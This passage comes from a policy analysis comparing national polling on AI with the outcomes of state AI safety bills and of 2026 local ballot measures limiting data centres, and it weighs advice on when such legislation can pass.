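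The table lists these cases alongside the nearest national poll results. The last column has a figure only where a poll included a question about something close to the measure or about regulation in general.

| Measure | Result | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Name technology as a top problem (Gallup) | Policy support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | 51% | About 0.4% | 62% of Californians support the bill |
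| Ten-year block on state AI laws | Removed by the Senate, July 2025 | 50% | Under 1% | |
| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | 50% | Under 1% | |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025 | 50% | 1% | 65% say government regulates AI too little |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, July 2026 | 52% | Under 0.5% | 68% say government regulates AI too little |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not passed by December 2026 | 52% | 1% | 64% say AI is developing too fast |

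Sentiment and salience were nearly the same whether a measure passed or failed, so neither can explain the difference. Policy support may have been necessary for the laws that passed, but it was also high for the measures that failed. The successful laws mostly required companies to disclose information and report incidents, while the failed ones would have created a new regulator, banned a technology or taken power from the states. National figures could hide differences between states, but opinion in California is unlikely to have changed enough in one year to explain both a veto and a signature.

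### Data centres

Opposition to the data centres that run AI has changed much faster than opinion on AI itself. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked mostly the same people about both in February–March and June–July 2026.

| View | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |
| Democrats who oppose them | 57% | 69% |
| Republicans who oppose them | 39% | 54% |
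| Government regulates AI too little | 65% | 68% |
| AI will have a negative impact on the country | 42% | 39% |

The 12-point rise in opposition is much larger than sampling error, and it was about the same when Annenberg counted only people who answered both surveys. The changes in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. A forecaster who followed general sentiment about AI would therefore have missed the largest change in the survey. In October, ABC News found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed them in their own communities.

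The opposition soon turned into local law. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, and chose to limit development in 40 of them. Voters had also chosen limits in all six measures decided earlier that year. Of the 50 measures scheduled for 2026, 24 were bans or moratoriums, some of which paused permits for 180 days or a year. Another ten were advisory.

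In November, voters approved 27 of the 28 measures in which a yes vote meant limiting data centres and rejected all 13 in which it meant allowing or supporting them, so a habit of voting yes doesn't explain these results. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where people rejected extra reviews for industrial projects (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

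However, the places that voted were not a random sample. In *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, Byrne (2026) counted 38 measures by September, 31 of which residents had put on the ballot by petition. Opponents are most likely to collect enough signatures where they are numerous or well organised, so they will win a larger share of the vote in these places than they would nationally.

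Local burdens are a plausible reason for the speed. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity demand, noise and land use. People near a site would notice these every day, while most of the benefits of AI go elsewhere. Jain reported a similar pattern for jobs. Voters opposed bans on automation in most industries but supported them in software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries already most exposed to AI.

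But data centre bans also had an easier route into law. A town's residents could write a ban, collect signatures and enact it themselves, without having to persuade a committee or governor. The cause did worse at state level in Ohio, where campaigners for a constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July. In October, 71 percent of Ohioans in a Bowling Green State University poll favoured a temporary ban on new construction. A permanent limit is a stronger measure, but the failure suggests that local costs and widespread support aren't enough to pass a measure without an easy procedure for enacting it.

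We therefore can't tell how much of the gap between data-centre bans and AI safety laws comes from the type of worry rather than the procedure. A statewide vote on an AI safety law would help, because people who fear advanced AI could then vote directly on a law, as people who fear noise and higher bills can.

Local bans on data centres don't necessarily make AI safer either. A company that can't build in Sunbury, Ohio, can look for a site in another town, and its models will be no safer there. Many bans together might slow the growth of computing power, but hardly any of the local measures deal with what developers do with it. Data centres have nevertheless become an issue in national politics. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, made them central to his campaign for the Senate in Ohio and called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". Brown won, but the election involved many issues,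 so his win alone can't show how much data centres contributed.

### The timing advice against the record

A legislator who had followed ITIF's advice since May 2023 would have supported none of the three state laws, because national polls haven't shown the public reaching the final stage of the panic cycle. ITIF could reply that the laws were mistakes. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, the New York law hasn't taken effect yet, and nobody has measured whether they prevent harm or hold back useful products.

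Downs's advice to act at the peak of public attention has not been properly tested for AI in general, because so few people have named AI as a top problem. But the three state laws passed without a peak, so modest rules don't seem to need one. This may be because officials who hear mainly from companies and scientists can agree on rules that companies will accept, as Nisbet and Huge's work on genetically modified crops suggests. A law that most of the industry opposes may need far more public attention. The data-centre votes are the best evidence for this, although pollsters haven't tracked how many people rank data centres among their top issues.

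Ramzanali's advice can't be tested until there is a crash, and investment in AI was still strong in late 2026. A crash might also weaken support for safety rules while strengthening support for the economic reforms on his list. If AI companies were going bankrupt, voters might worry more about their pensions and less about losing control of AI. In that case, laws on advanced AI would have a better chance of passing before a crash than after it.

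Preparing for events has more support, but an event doesn't guarantee a law. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a priority for voters. Jain compared the situation to abortion, where polls didn't show how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court had overturned Roe v. Wade. The Fukushima accident similarly changed opinion in several countries, but their governments responded differently. Germany decided within months to close all its reactors by 2022, while Sweden kept the policy it had adopted the year before. A forecaster who had predicted the accident and the change in opinion would still have needed to know which parties were in power and what they had already promised to do.
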